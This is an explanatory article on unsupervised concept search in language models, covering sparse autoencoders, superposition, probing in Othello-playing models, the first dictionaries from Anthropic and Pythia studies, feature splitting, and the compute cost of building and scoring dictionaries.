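# Unsupervised search for interpretable concepts in language models

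## Searching a language model for concepts without labels

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Each layer of the network turns every token into a long list of numbers. These numbers hold information about the text so far, for instance that the passage is in French or that a bracket is still open, but what they represent is not labelled. Unsupervised concept search is a family of methods for finding human-readable units in these numbers without examples labelled by people. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns a long list of candidate units from these numbers.

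The search belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by how its parts work. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why the parts matter with a model that refuses a user's request. The model may refuse because it represents the request as toxic, or because the request mentions a demographic group that often appears in toxic text. The refusal looks the same either way, but a model that recognises toxicity is far more likely to behave sensibly on requests unlike those in its training data.

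### Activations, directions and superposition

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token, and each position in the vector is a neuron. A concept is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents and may use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that a concept need not have a natural human description. A search for readable units may therefore miss some of what a model represents, even if it works well.

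Finding concepts in a language model requires a search because most neurons don't stand for a single concept. If they did, a researcher could go through the neurons one by one and note when each is active. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a high value on it could indicate any of these kinds of text.

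The natural next candidate is a direction, a weighted combination of neurons:

$$d = \alpha h_1 + \beta h_2 + \dots + b$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the values of two neurons, and the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $b$ are the same for every input. For example, French text might raise both neurons by 1, while legal text raises neuron 1 by 1 and lowers neuron 2 by 1. Taken alone, neuron 1 looks polysemantic because both kinds of text raise it. But French text changes only the sum $h_1 + h_2$, which rises by 2, and legal text changes only the difference $h_1 - h_2$, which also rises by 2. The two concepts are therefore separate, but each lies along a combination of the neurons instead of a single one.

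That example has as many neurons as concepts. A real model probably has far more concepts than neurons, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give this as a hypothesised cause of polysemantic neurons. Under the hypothesis of superposition, a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation as a sum,

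$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ in the current text and $w_i$ is its direction. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Any further concept must overlap with some of them, and a reading taken along one direction then picks up a little of its neighbours. Shi and colleagues call this interference.

Overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. In the extreme case, two concepts share a single neuron, one pushing it up and the other pushing it down. When only one of them is present, the sign of the neuron's activation shows which. A ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, can separate the two. Shi and colleagues report that as the two concepts become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all the variance of both, while the best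 linear decoder recovers half. A plain weighted sum may therefore not recover concepts stored in superposition.

Superposition has not been established for large language models, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because they also arise when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. In the example of French and legal texts above, a polysemantic neuron arose with only two concepts and two neurons.

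### Mediators and the indirect effect

A direction may go along with a concept and still play no part in what the model does next. To tell the cases apart, Mueller and colleagues organise their survey around mediators. A mediator is a part of the model, such as a neuron, a direction, a subspace of several directions or a whole layer, through which an input affects the output. The size of its influence is its indirect effect, the change in the output when an experimenter sets the mediator to a different value and leaves the input as it was:

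$$\mathrm{IE} = m(V = v \mid X = x) - m(\mathrm{do}(V = v') \mid X = x)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the input, $V$ is the mediator, $v$ is its natural value on that input, and $v'$ is the value the experimenter imposes. The quantity $m$ is whatever the study measures, often the probability of a certain next token. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 0.7 as the next word in a sentence about a woman. The experimenter sets one direction to its value in a matching sentence about a man, and the probability falls to 0.2. The indirect effect of the direction on this input is 0.5. The result depends on the replacement value, so experiments that use zero, an average over many texts, or a value from a contrasting sentence can identify different parts of the model.

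Researchers can test every neuron in a layer individually. For a layer of $N$ neurons, this takes $N$ runs of the model for each input, which is slow but possible. They can't test every group of neurons, because there are about $2^N$ groups, or every direction, because there are infinitely many. They therefore need to choose a manageable set of directions to test, which they can do with or without labels.

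### Search with labels, and what it missed in Othello

Researchers who have labels usually search by training a probe, a classifier that predicts a named property from the activations. They collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it, record the activations and fit the probe to find the direction that best separates the two groups. Alignment search requires more from the researcher, who must propose a causal account of how the model does a task and supply pairs of inputs that differ in one variable of that account. An optimiser then looks for a subspace whose value, when copied from one input of a pair to the other, changes the model's answer as the account predicts.

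Probes produce false positives because an activation can carry information that the model never uses. More basically, both methods can find only what someone thought to look for. Mueller and colleagues point out that a failed search also doesn't show how the hypothesis was wrong.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model on Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board in which each move flips the opponent's enclosed discs to the mover's colour. The model had eight layers of 512 neurons each. Its training data covered 20 million random but legal games, given only as lists of moves, such as A4 or H6, with no boards or rules. After training, the next move the model rated most likely was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before.

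Li and colleagues then tested whether the model represented the state of the board. They trained probes on its activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which read off a single direction per answer, had error rates of at least 20% at every layer. Probes with an extra non-linear layer got the error down to 1.7%. This suggested that the model represented the board in a non-linear form. When the researchers edited the activations until the non-linear probe's output matched a different board, the model's moves changed to fit that board, which supported the claim that this representation affected its moves.

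In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same model to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, whereas probes for black and white had reached at most 75.0% when linear and 98.7% when non-linear. The model did have a linear representation of the board, in terms of "mine" and "yours".

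The older linear probes failed because they looked for black and white discs, while the model represents discs as "mine" or the opponent's. The model predicts both players' moves in turn, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and no fixed direction can stand for black throughout. A non-linear probe can recover the colours by combining "mine" with whose turn it is. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that the model's scheme is more natural because finding the legal moves requires knowing only which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's.

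Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. In each of 1,000 test positions, they picked a square and added the direction for the opposite owner to the activations. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting wrong moves and missing ones. Adding the direction reduced the average from 2.723 errors to 0.10. The earlier editing method, guided by the non-linear probe for black and white, reduced it to 0.12. That method relied on a less natural description of the board but worked almost as well, so success in steering a model is poor evidence about which variables the model uses.

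The model represents more than which discs are "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped, which nobody had expected the model to need. They found that from about the middle of the game, the model often has the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, so some other computation must contribute. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended this work to seven language models and concluded that all of them learn the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy in linking internal representations to the board without supervision. It seems well established that the models represent the board, but much less certain which other concepts they represent with it.

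Mueller and colleagues take the story as a reason to search for directions without deciding in advance what they should mean. It is a good reason, but the story shows only that such a search is needed, not that it would work. Nanda and colleagues found "mine" and "yours" by using a better hypothesis and a different set of labels, not an unsupervised method.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Unsupervised search looks for structure in a model's activations without using labels. Clustering, principal component analysis and matrix factorisation all do this. Most current work on language models uses the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions in a large learned list. The list is called the dictionary, and each entry is called a latent. A latent has a direction, which is fixed after training, and its own activation on each token, which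 is zero on most tokens. Many papers call latents "features" but also use that word for the model's own concepts, which makes it easy to miss the question of whether the two coincide.

Researchers first run the language model over a large body of text and record its activations at one place, for instance at the output of a middle layer. The encoder of the SAE takes such an activation $h$ and computes how strongly each latent is present:

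$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e)$$

The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its strength:

$$\hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary's directions. The vector $b_d$ is a constant starting point, roughly a typical activation. $b_e$ sets how strong the evidence for a latent must be before it switches on. The dictionary has several times as many latents as the layer has neurons because the search is meant to undo superposition.

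Training adjusts all these weights so as to lower a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The sparsity term, called L1, is the sum of the latents' activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. The network could halve the L1 term without changing the copy by doubling the length of every direction and halving every latent's activation. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

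In a toy example of these steps, a layer has two neurons and its dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The starting point $b_d$ is (1, 1) and the activation is (3, 1.1). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and $b_e$ is −0.2 for each latent.

1. Subtracting the starting point leaves (2, 0.1).
2. Multiplying by the three directions gives 2, 0.1 and −1.28 as the evidence for the three latents.
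3. Adding −0.2 gives 1.8, −0.1 and −1.48, and the ReLU turns this into the code (1.8, 0, 0). One latent is active.
4. The decoder computes 1.8 × (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2.8, 1).

The copy differs from the original by 0.2 and 0.1, so the reconstruction term is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, the sparsity term is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, and the loss is 0.77. The code (2, 0.1, 0) would have rebuilt the activation exactly, but its loss would have been higher, at 0.4 × 2.1 = 0.84. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the less accurate copy. The sparsity term removes the weak second latent, as intended, but it also lowers the first latent from 2 to 1.8, which serves no purpose. Researchers call this second effect shrinkage, and it is one reason they developed later versions of the method.

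The versions differ in how they enforce sparsity. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each rule to the same activation, with $b_e$ set to zero for all versions except L1.

| Version | Rule | Code for the toy activation |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The loss charges for the sum of the latents' activations. | (1.8, 0, 0) |
| TopK | The encoder keeps the k largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero. | (2, 0, 0) with k = 1 |
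| BatchTopK | The encoder keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of tokens, k per token on average, and after training applies one fixed threshold. | (2, 0, 0) or (2, 0.1, 0), depending on the batch |
| JumpReLU | Each latent learns a threshold; values above it pass unchanged, and values below it become zero. | (2, 0, 0) with a threshold of 0.5 |

Nearly every paper reports two numbers for a trained SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, which is 1 for the toy activation. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces, where 100% means a perfect copy and 0% means the reconstruction is no better than always giving the average activation. More active latents make a better copy, so two dictionaries are hard to compare unless they have the same L0 or the same explained variance.

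The search uses no labels, so a person or another language model then has to look at the texts on which a latent is most active and write a description. Mueller and colleagues call this step laborious and expensive. They add that descriptions in words often cover cases where the unit is inactive and omit cases where it is active.

### What the search does not guarantee

Mueller and colleagues, writing in Computational Linguistics in March 2026, note that unsupervised search finds human-interpretable concepts relatively quickly and without labelled data, and that researchers can afterwards test whether those concepts affect the model's behaviour. They also note that the method does not guarantee that the concepts are faithful to the model's own, or that the set is complete or free of redundancy. A dictionary could still have all three properties without a guarantee, so experiments are needed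 to measure how far real dictionaries fall short. Those experiments require testable definitions of faithfulness, completeness and redundancy.

A recovered set is faithful if its latents correspond to variables that the model uses in its computation. To test this, experimenters can change one latent and measure the indirect effect. Barez and colleagues propose testing for necessity (does the concept disappear from the model's responses when the latent is turned off?), sufficiency (does turning on this latent alone produce the behaviour?) and specificity (is the effect limited to the concept?). A latent for French that fails all three tests describes the text but is not part of the model's computation. Failing only the necessity test is weaker evidence against a latent, because the model may store the same information elsewhere.

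A set of concepts is complete if it contains every concept the model uses at the place searched. One missing concept disproves completeness, but confirming it would require a full list of the model's concepts, which exists only where researchers have built the data themselves. For an ordinary language model, researchers can partly check completeness by testing whether the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct still affects the output. If it does, the reconstruction is missing something the model uses.

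A set of latents is redundant if several of them represent the same concept, or if some can reproduce another. Researchers can partly check for this without knowing the model's concepts by comparing the latents' directions, counting how often two latents are active together, and trying to reconstruct one latent from a few others. It is harder to tell whether two similar latents represent one concept or two closely related ones, because that depends on what the model distinguishes.

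All three checks are limited because nobody knows beforehand what a language model's true concepts are. Training therefore cannot reward an SAE for finding them, and Mueller and colleagues note that reconstruction serves only as a proxy. Suppose a model with two neurons stores "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), and the two concepts always occur together at equal strength in the training texts. The activation is then (1, 1). A dictionary with the model's two concepts reconstructs it exactly, with an L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary with one latent for "red square", along the diagonal, also reconstructs it exactly, but with one active latent instead of two and an L1 penalty of about 1.41. Training would therefore favor the second dictionary, even though it lacks the model's two concepts.

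Researchers can still compare two dictionaries, and routinely do. But according to Mueller and colleagues, there is no absolute measure of how close a dictionary comes to the ideal one, and a unique ideal may not exist.

### Four claims that papers run together

"The SAE found the concept of French" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for the others. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and distinguishes four claims.

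A search achieves recovery if it finds the concepts that produced the activations. Researchers can test this directly only when they already know those concepts, as with artificial data. Low reconstruction error does not show that a search has recovered them.

A latent has a readable meaning if a description in words fits it. A few striking texts on which the latent is active are weak evidence of this, because someone chose them. A better test is whether the description predicts the latent's activity on new texts, including near misses. For a latent described as "French", near misses include Italian texts and English texts about Paris. A description can pass this test even if the model doesn't use the latent.

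A latent is faithful to the mechanism if it takes part in the model's normal computation. Testing this requires an intervention, but even a successful intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which researchers edited a direction and the model's answer changed as they had hoped. The direction mixed two components. One tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit carried the signal from the first to the second, so it changed the answer along a route that the model does not use by itself. Experimenters can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model does not rely on a latent, because a parallel route takes over when they remove it.

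Latents are useful if they help with some task, such as classifying texts or steering a model, so their usefulness depends on the task as much as on the latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite one system that removes language identity from text representations so that a search engine can match documents across languages, and a benchmark where the goal is to strengthen language identity so that a model answers in the chosen language. A fair test compares the latents with the best simpler method given the same information, such as a probe on the original activations. A latent that does better in this test is worth using for the task, regardless of what the model itself does with that direction.

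## The first dictionaries, from a one-layer transformer and small Pythia models

Two studies made sparse autoencoders popular in the autumn of 2023. In September, Huben and colleagues posted a preprint on their search of small models from Pythia, a family of open language models. In October, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described a search of an even smaller model, which the team had trained at Anthropic. Both groups asked whether a dictionary learned without labels contains latents that people can interpret, and whether those latents are easier to interpret than neurons.

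The Anthropic model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with a single layer. An attention block moves information between tokens, and then a block of 512 neurons, the MLP, processes each token separately. The SAE learned to rebuild these neurons' activations. Bricken and colleagues chose one layer because such a model probably has fewer concepts to find. Each latent also has a nearly linear effect on the output, so researchers can use its direction and the model's weights to work out which next tokens it makes more likely. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that results from such a simple model may not carry over to deeper ones.

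Huben and colleagues did search deeper models. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Huben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One layer with 512 neurons | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 6 and 24 layers |
| Place searched | MLP neurons | Mainly the residual stream, with 512 or 1,024 numbers per token |
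| Text | The Pile, a large public collection | The Pile |
| Activations for training | 8 billion | 5 to 50 million |
| Latents | 512 to 131,072, with most analysis on a dictionary of 4,096 | Half to eight times the length of the activation vector |
| Labelling | Claude 2, plus a human rater for a sample | GPT-4 for descriptions, GPT-3.5 for testing them |

A training run on the Pythia models took less than an hour on one graphics processor. For the one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 were never active on 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. They left both groups out of their further analyses.

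### A latent for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues examined a few latents in detail, which they picked because they were easy to check. One is active on text in Arabic script, which includes Farsi and Urdu as well as Arabic. Software can recognise the script from its character codes, so the researchers could score each piece of text $s$ automatically:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

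The score is high when the text is much more likely in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole. It was used only to test the latent after the SAE was trained.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. This share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5, so a weak activation is poor evidence of Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues point out that weak activations also have less effect on the model's output, but they caution that this pattern might mean the latent's direction is slightly off.

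The latent also misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on five instances of "al-", the Arabic word for "the", and another latent for Arabic script was active on all five. Many Arabic characters are split into two tokens, and the latent is usually active only on the second, while yet another latent is active on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's correlation with the automatic score was 0.74, lowered by both false alarms and misses. The dictionary has at least four latents for Arabic and related scripts, so no single latent covers the whole concept.

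To see whether the latent matters to the model, Bricken and colleagues turned it off by subtracting its contribution from the activation:

$$h' = h - z_i d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the latent's activation and $d_i$ its direction. This edit leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged, including whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend edits of this kind because replacing $h$ with an edited reconstruction would mix the effect of the latent with that of a poor reconstruction. With the latent off, the model gave lower probabilities to the correct tokens in Arabic script. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts share.

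The researchers then gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and held the latent at the highest value they had observed. The model would normally have continued counting, but it produced Arabic script.

Someone inspecting neurons one at a time would have missed the Arabic-script latent. When Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron, they found only one example containing Arabic script. The neuron that best tracks the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent's direction combines many neurons, 27 of them with a weight of at least 0.1.

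Bricken and colleagues also found a similar latent in the dictionary of a second transformer, trained on the same data from a different random start. The two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91, so the first latent was not an accident of one training run. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

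### Labelling and scoring the rest

A few hand-picked latents may not be typical, so one of the researchers scored a fairer sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He rated 412 ranges of activation from 162 latents and neurons, on a scale up to 14, for whether he could find a specific meaning that fitted both the texts and the effect on the output. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means he could not even guess what the neuron represented. He included weak activations as well as strong ones because a polysemantic neuron can appear to have one meaning in its strongest examples alone.

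Human rating is too slow for thousands of latents, so both groups also used language models. They adapted a procedure from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2. Huben and colleagues' version has the following steps.

1. Record the latent's activation on each token of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
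2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and ask it when the latent is active.
3. Give GPT-3.5 this description and have it predict the activation on every token of five other strong fragments and five random ones.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is the latent's score.

A score of 1 means that the description predicts the latent perfectly, and a score near 0 means that it is useless. The first five latents in one Pythia dictionary had these scores:

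| GPT-4's description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

Even the better descriptions predict activations only moderately well, and one is worse than no description, so the case for the dictionary rests on how its latents compare with alternatives. Huben and colleagues scored 150 latents and equal numbers of neurons, random directions, and directions from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The latents scored far higher than everything else in the early layers, but their lead shrank in later layers. In the fifth of the six layers they did about as well as ICA, and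 in the last they offered minimal improvement. Huben and colleagues suggest that later latents may be harder to describe from the input alone because what matters about them is their effect on the output.

Bricken and colleagues made the test harder by including weak activations and familiar tokens in unfamiliar contexts. Claude still predicted the activations of latents significantly better than those of neurons. They also gave Claude only a description of a latent or neuron and asked whether that latent or neuron would make a certain next token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

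The comparison with neurons is more trustworthy than any single score. When Huben and colleagues used only random fragments, all scores fell significantly, but the latents stayed ahead. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* examined GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal efficacy. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices in the labelling pipeline account for most of the variance in such scores. A high score may not require a trained model, since Bricken and colleagues got a higher median automated score from a transformer with shuffled weights than from the trained one.

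### Effects on the Pythia models

Labelling scores only cover the texts on which a latent is active, so Huben and colleagues also tested how latents affect the model's predictions. One latent in their dictionary is active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it lowered the model's prediction of "s" more than that of any other next token, which is consistent with the model using the latent to complete words such as "let's".

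A larger test used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". The researchers ran Pythia-410M on a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded the latents' activations. They then ran the original sentence with some latents set to the recorded values and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the second version.

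Changing a few latents brought the predictions closer to the target than changing the same number of PCA directions, and the edits were smaller. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which is evidence that sparsity helps isolate what matters for a task. But an algorithm had selected the latents in order of their effect on the output. Also, as in Othello, an edit can succeed without using the model's own variables.

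### Feature splitting

When Bricken and colleagues enlarged the dictionary, single latents broke up into several narrower ones, an effect they called feature splitting. Their clearest example involves base64, which writes any data, such as an image, as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, apparently active on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

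Two of the three latents were easy to tell apart: one is active mainly on letters and the other on digits. Two neighbouring digits would normally form a single token, so a token made of digits is unlikely to precede another. The latent for digits therefore gives much less support to digits as the next token.

The third latent puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings that activated it most strongly. Those strings encoded ordinary text, while the strongest examples for the other two latents did not. Search without labels is meant to find distinctions like this one, which nobody had thought to look for. The distinction emerged from the same splitting that makes it hard to count the concepts in the dictionary.

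Other families grew much larger. One of the bigger dictionaries had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics or physics. The Pythia dictionaries also had separate latents for the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't".

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of latents which an unlimited dictionary would find. Many of these would have similar directions because they have similar effects on the model, and a small dictionary would merge them. If so, the size of a dictionary determines how finely it separates the latents, and the exact size matters less than one might expect. A larger dictionary is not simply a finer version of a smaller one, though, because latents sometimes merge as well as split when the dictionary grows.

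They also consider that some concepts may be continuous families with no natural division into directions, so a dictionary could keep splitting them and there might be no right number of directions. Huben and colleagues lean toward the same view for a different reason. As they varied the sparsity penalty, the accuracy of the copy changed smoothly with the number of active latents, with no bend that would suggest a natural stopping point. They call this some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists, but say that confirming it would take many more experiments.

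Splitting also makes it uncertain whether the latents are faithful. A model could represent "the" and physics separately, and the SAE could still learn a latent for "the" in physics, because the sparsity penalty favours one combined latent, as it did with "red square". Bricken and colleagues accept that their penalty may push too far towards combined latents, but they expect the model to have some combined concepts of its own. With two separate concepts, the model could only add its support for words that follow "the" to its support for words common in physics. With a combined concept, it can favour the particular nouns that follow "the" in physics. This argument is plausible, but neither study had a way to tell which latents came from the model and which from the penalty.

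Some duplicate latents are harder to justify. Neel Nanda, who had found the "mine" and "yours" directions in an Othello-playing model, repeated the search on another one-layer model for a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper. A significant fraction of his latents were readable, but more than half were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare latents detected the same direction, and he could not work out what it meant.

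### How much the dictionaries left out

Both studies offer only indirect evidence of completeness. Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's copy and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The increase in prediction error was 21% of the increase from removing the activations altogether, so they describe the dictionary as recovering 79% of the layer's contribution. A dictionary with 131,072 latents and the same sparsity penalty recovered 94.5%.

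They regard such percentages as overestimates, because a model without its MLP is an especially poor baseline. A dictionary could also recover a large share of the loss while missing many rare concepts, because these contribute little to the loss. Larger dictionaries kept revealing rarer latents, which suggested to the researchers that they had not found all the concepts in even this small model.

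The losses in the Pythia models were easier to see. When Huben and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one layer of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstruction of it, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so this is like going from 25 equally likely tokens to 40. The gap matters for what they call an "ambitious dream" of the field, a complete list of a model's concepts that would guarantee the model won't deceive or do other dangerous things.

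The two studies showed that dictionaries learned without labels contain readable latents, and that some of these latents affect the output as their descriptions suggest. They did not show whether a whole dictionary is faithful or complete. Later researchers studied those questions using artificial activations whose concepts they knew, and using known concepts such as first letters, where they found feature absorption. They also stitched latents from one dictionary into another, repeated the search from different random seeds, and scored random models as controls.

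## Cost, speed and missed rare concepts in production-size models

Researchers could afford to build the first dictionaries because the models were tiny. Less than a year later, Anthropic searched Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, for concepts, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4. Their results give an idea of how much the method costs on large models and how many of those models' concepts it finds.

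When Mueller and colleagues call unsupervised search relatively quick, the alternative they have in mind is testing directions one at a time. A dictionary replaces the infinitely many possible directions with a finite list of latents. In an appendix, Mueller and colleagues estimate how the number of runs of the model grows for each method of finding the parts that matter most for a behaviour:

| Method | Candidates | Runs of the model grow with |
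|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Single neurons | Layers × neurons per layer |
| Exhaustive search | Groups of neurons | 2 to the power of (layers × neurons per layer) |
| Probing | Directions for one named concept | Layers |
| SAE with exhaustive scoring | Latents | Layers × latents per layer |
| SAE with gradient attribution | Latents | Nothing; the number is constant |

The estimates leave out training, so the search is quick only for someone who already has a trained SAE. According to Mueller and colleagues, training one can take over a day on an A100, a data-centre GPU, even if the language model has fewer than a billion parameters.

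### What a full set of dictionaries costs

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail for a worked example. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 26 layers and over two billion parameters. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, 32 times the 2,304 numbers in an activation, and took about 12 hours to train on one A100 with 500 million tokens. They searched only two of the layers. The table's results are calculated, not measured, on the assumption that the other 24 would need the same compute.

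| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | 500 million tokens × 2,304 numbers × 2 bytes × 26 layers | About 60 terabytes, if stored |
| Training | 12 hours × 26 layers | 312 GPU-hours, or 13 days on one GPU |
| Labelling | 73,728 latents × 26 layers × 10 fragments × 64 tokens | About 1.2 billion predicted activations |
| Finding the latents that matter for a task | 73,728 latents × 26 layers | About 1.9 million interventions per input |

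Researchers can avoid storing activations by training on them as the model computes them, but then they must rerun the model for each additional dictionary. The training figure covers only one sparsity level. Korznikov and colleagues used five, which would take 1,560 GPU-hours across all layers.

The labelling figure is for the procedure that Huben and colleagues used on the Pythia models, where a language model predicts each latent's activation on ten fragments of text. Larger dictionaries also make labelling harder, because their latents are more specific. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" gets a high score under the usual procedure, although it also covers many texts on which the latent is inactive.

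To catch such errors, researchers have to check many texts that fit the description. Gao and colleagues call this extremely expensive when GPT-4 makes the predictions, so they used a cheaper program. It takes up to 16 texts that activate a latent, cuts each to the shortest ending that still activates it, and replaces tokens that make no difference with wildcards. The resulting patterns take little compute to check but can capture only very simple meanings.

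The 1.9 million interventions are a worst case, which applies when experimenters want to turn latents on as well as off. Turning latents off takes fewer interventions, because most latents are inactive on any given token and setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing. If 160 latents are active at each layer, one of the levels Korznikov and colleagues used, a token has 4,160 active latents across the 26 layers. A prompt of 20 tokens would need about 83,000 interventions.

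### Gradient attribution as a shortcut

Researchers can score all the latents at once if they estimate the effects instead of measuring them. They run the model forwards, then work backwards from the output to compute the gradient, which gives the slope of the output measure $m$ in every direction of the activation $h$. Turning off latent $i$ moves the activation by $-z_i d_i$, so its estimated indirect effect is

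$$\mathrm{IE}_i \approx z_i \, (\nabla_h m \cdot d_i)$$

If a latent has an activation of 2 and the slope along its direction is 0.3, its score is 0.6. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of every latent in every layer.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly as the latent is turned down. Suppose instead that $m$ rises one-for-one with the latent's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 3 the slope is zero, so the latent's score is zero, even though turning the latent off would lower $m$ by 1.

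In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) compared the estimated and measured effects of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet and found a correlation of 0.8 in their case studies. One prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which the model should complete with "Sacramento". For this prompt, the five latents with the largest measured effects were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, Bryant's team.

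Someone reading the most active latents would probably have missed some of these. The Lakers latent was the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent the 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest measured effects, compared with eight of the ten that gradient attribution ranked highest.

When the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, as they should. But Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. With other comparison words, both methods could surface latents broadly related to trivia questions or places. The researchers often used gradient attribution to shortlist latents and then intervened on those, which seems a sensible compromise.

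### When a dictionary repays its cost

A researcher interested in one concept can use a probe instead of a dictionary. At each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a probe has 2,304 weights and a constant, while one of the SAEs above has about 340 million weights. With 2,000 labelled texts, running the model once on each gives the activations for all 26 layers, and fitting 26 probes to them takes little compute. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained a very large set of dictionaries, described in *Gemma Scope 2*, and acknowledge that such sets still take a lot of compute compared with probes.

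Researchers pay for a dictionary only once, however, so it can be cheaper if they use it for many concepts. Let $D$ be the cost of training and labelling the dictionary, $p$ the cost of a labelled dataset and a probe for one concept, and $s$ the cost of finding and checking a latent. The dictionary is cheaper for $n$ concepts if

$$n > \frac{D}{p - s}$$

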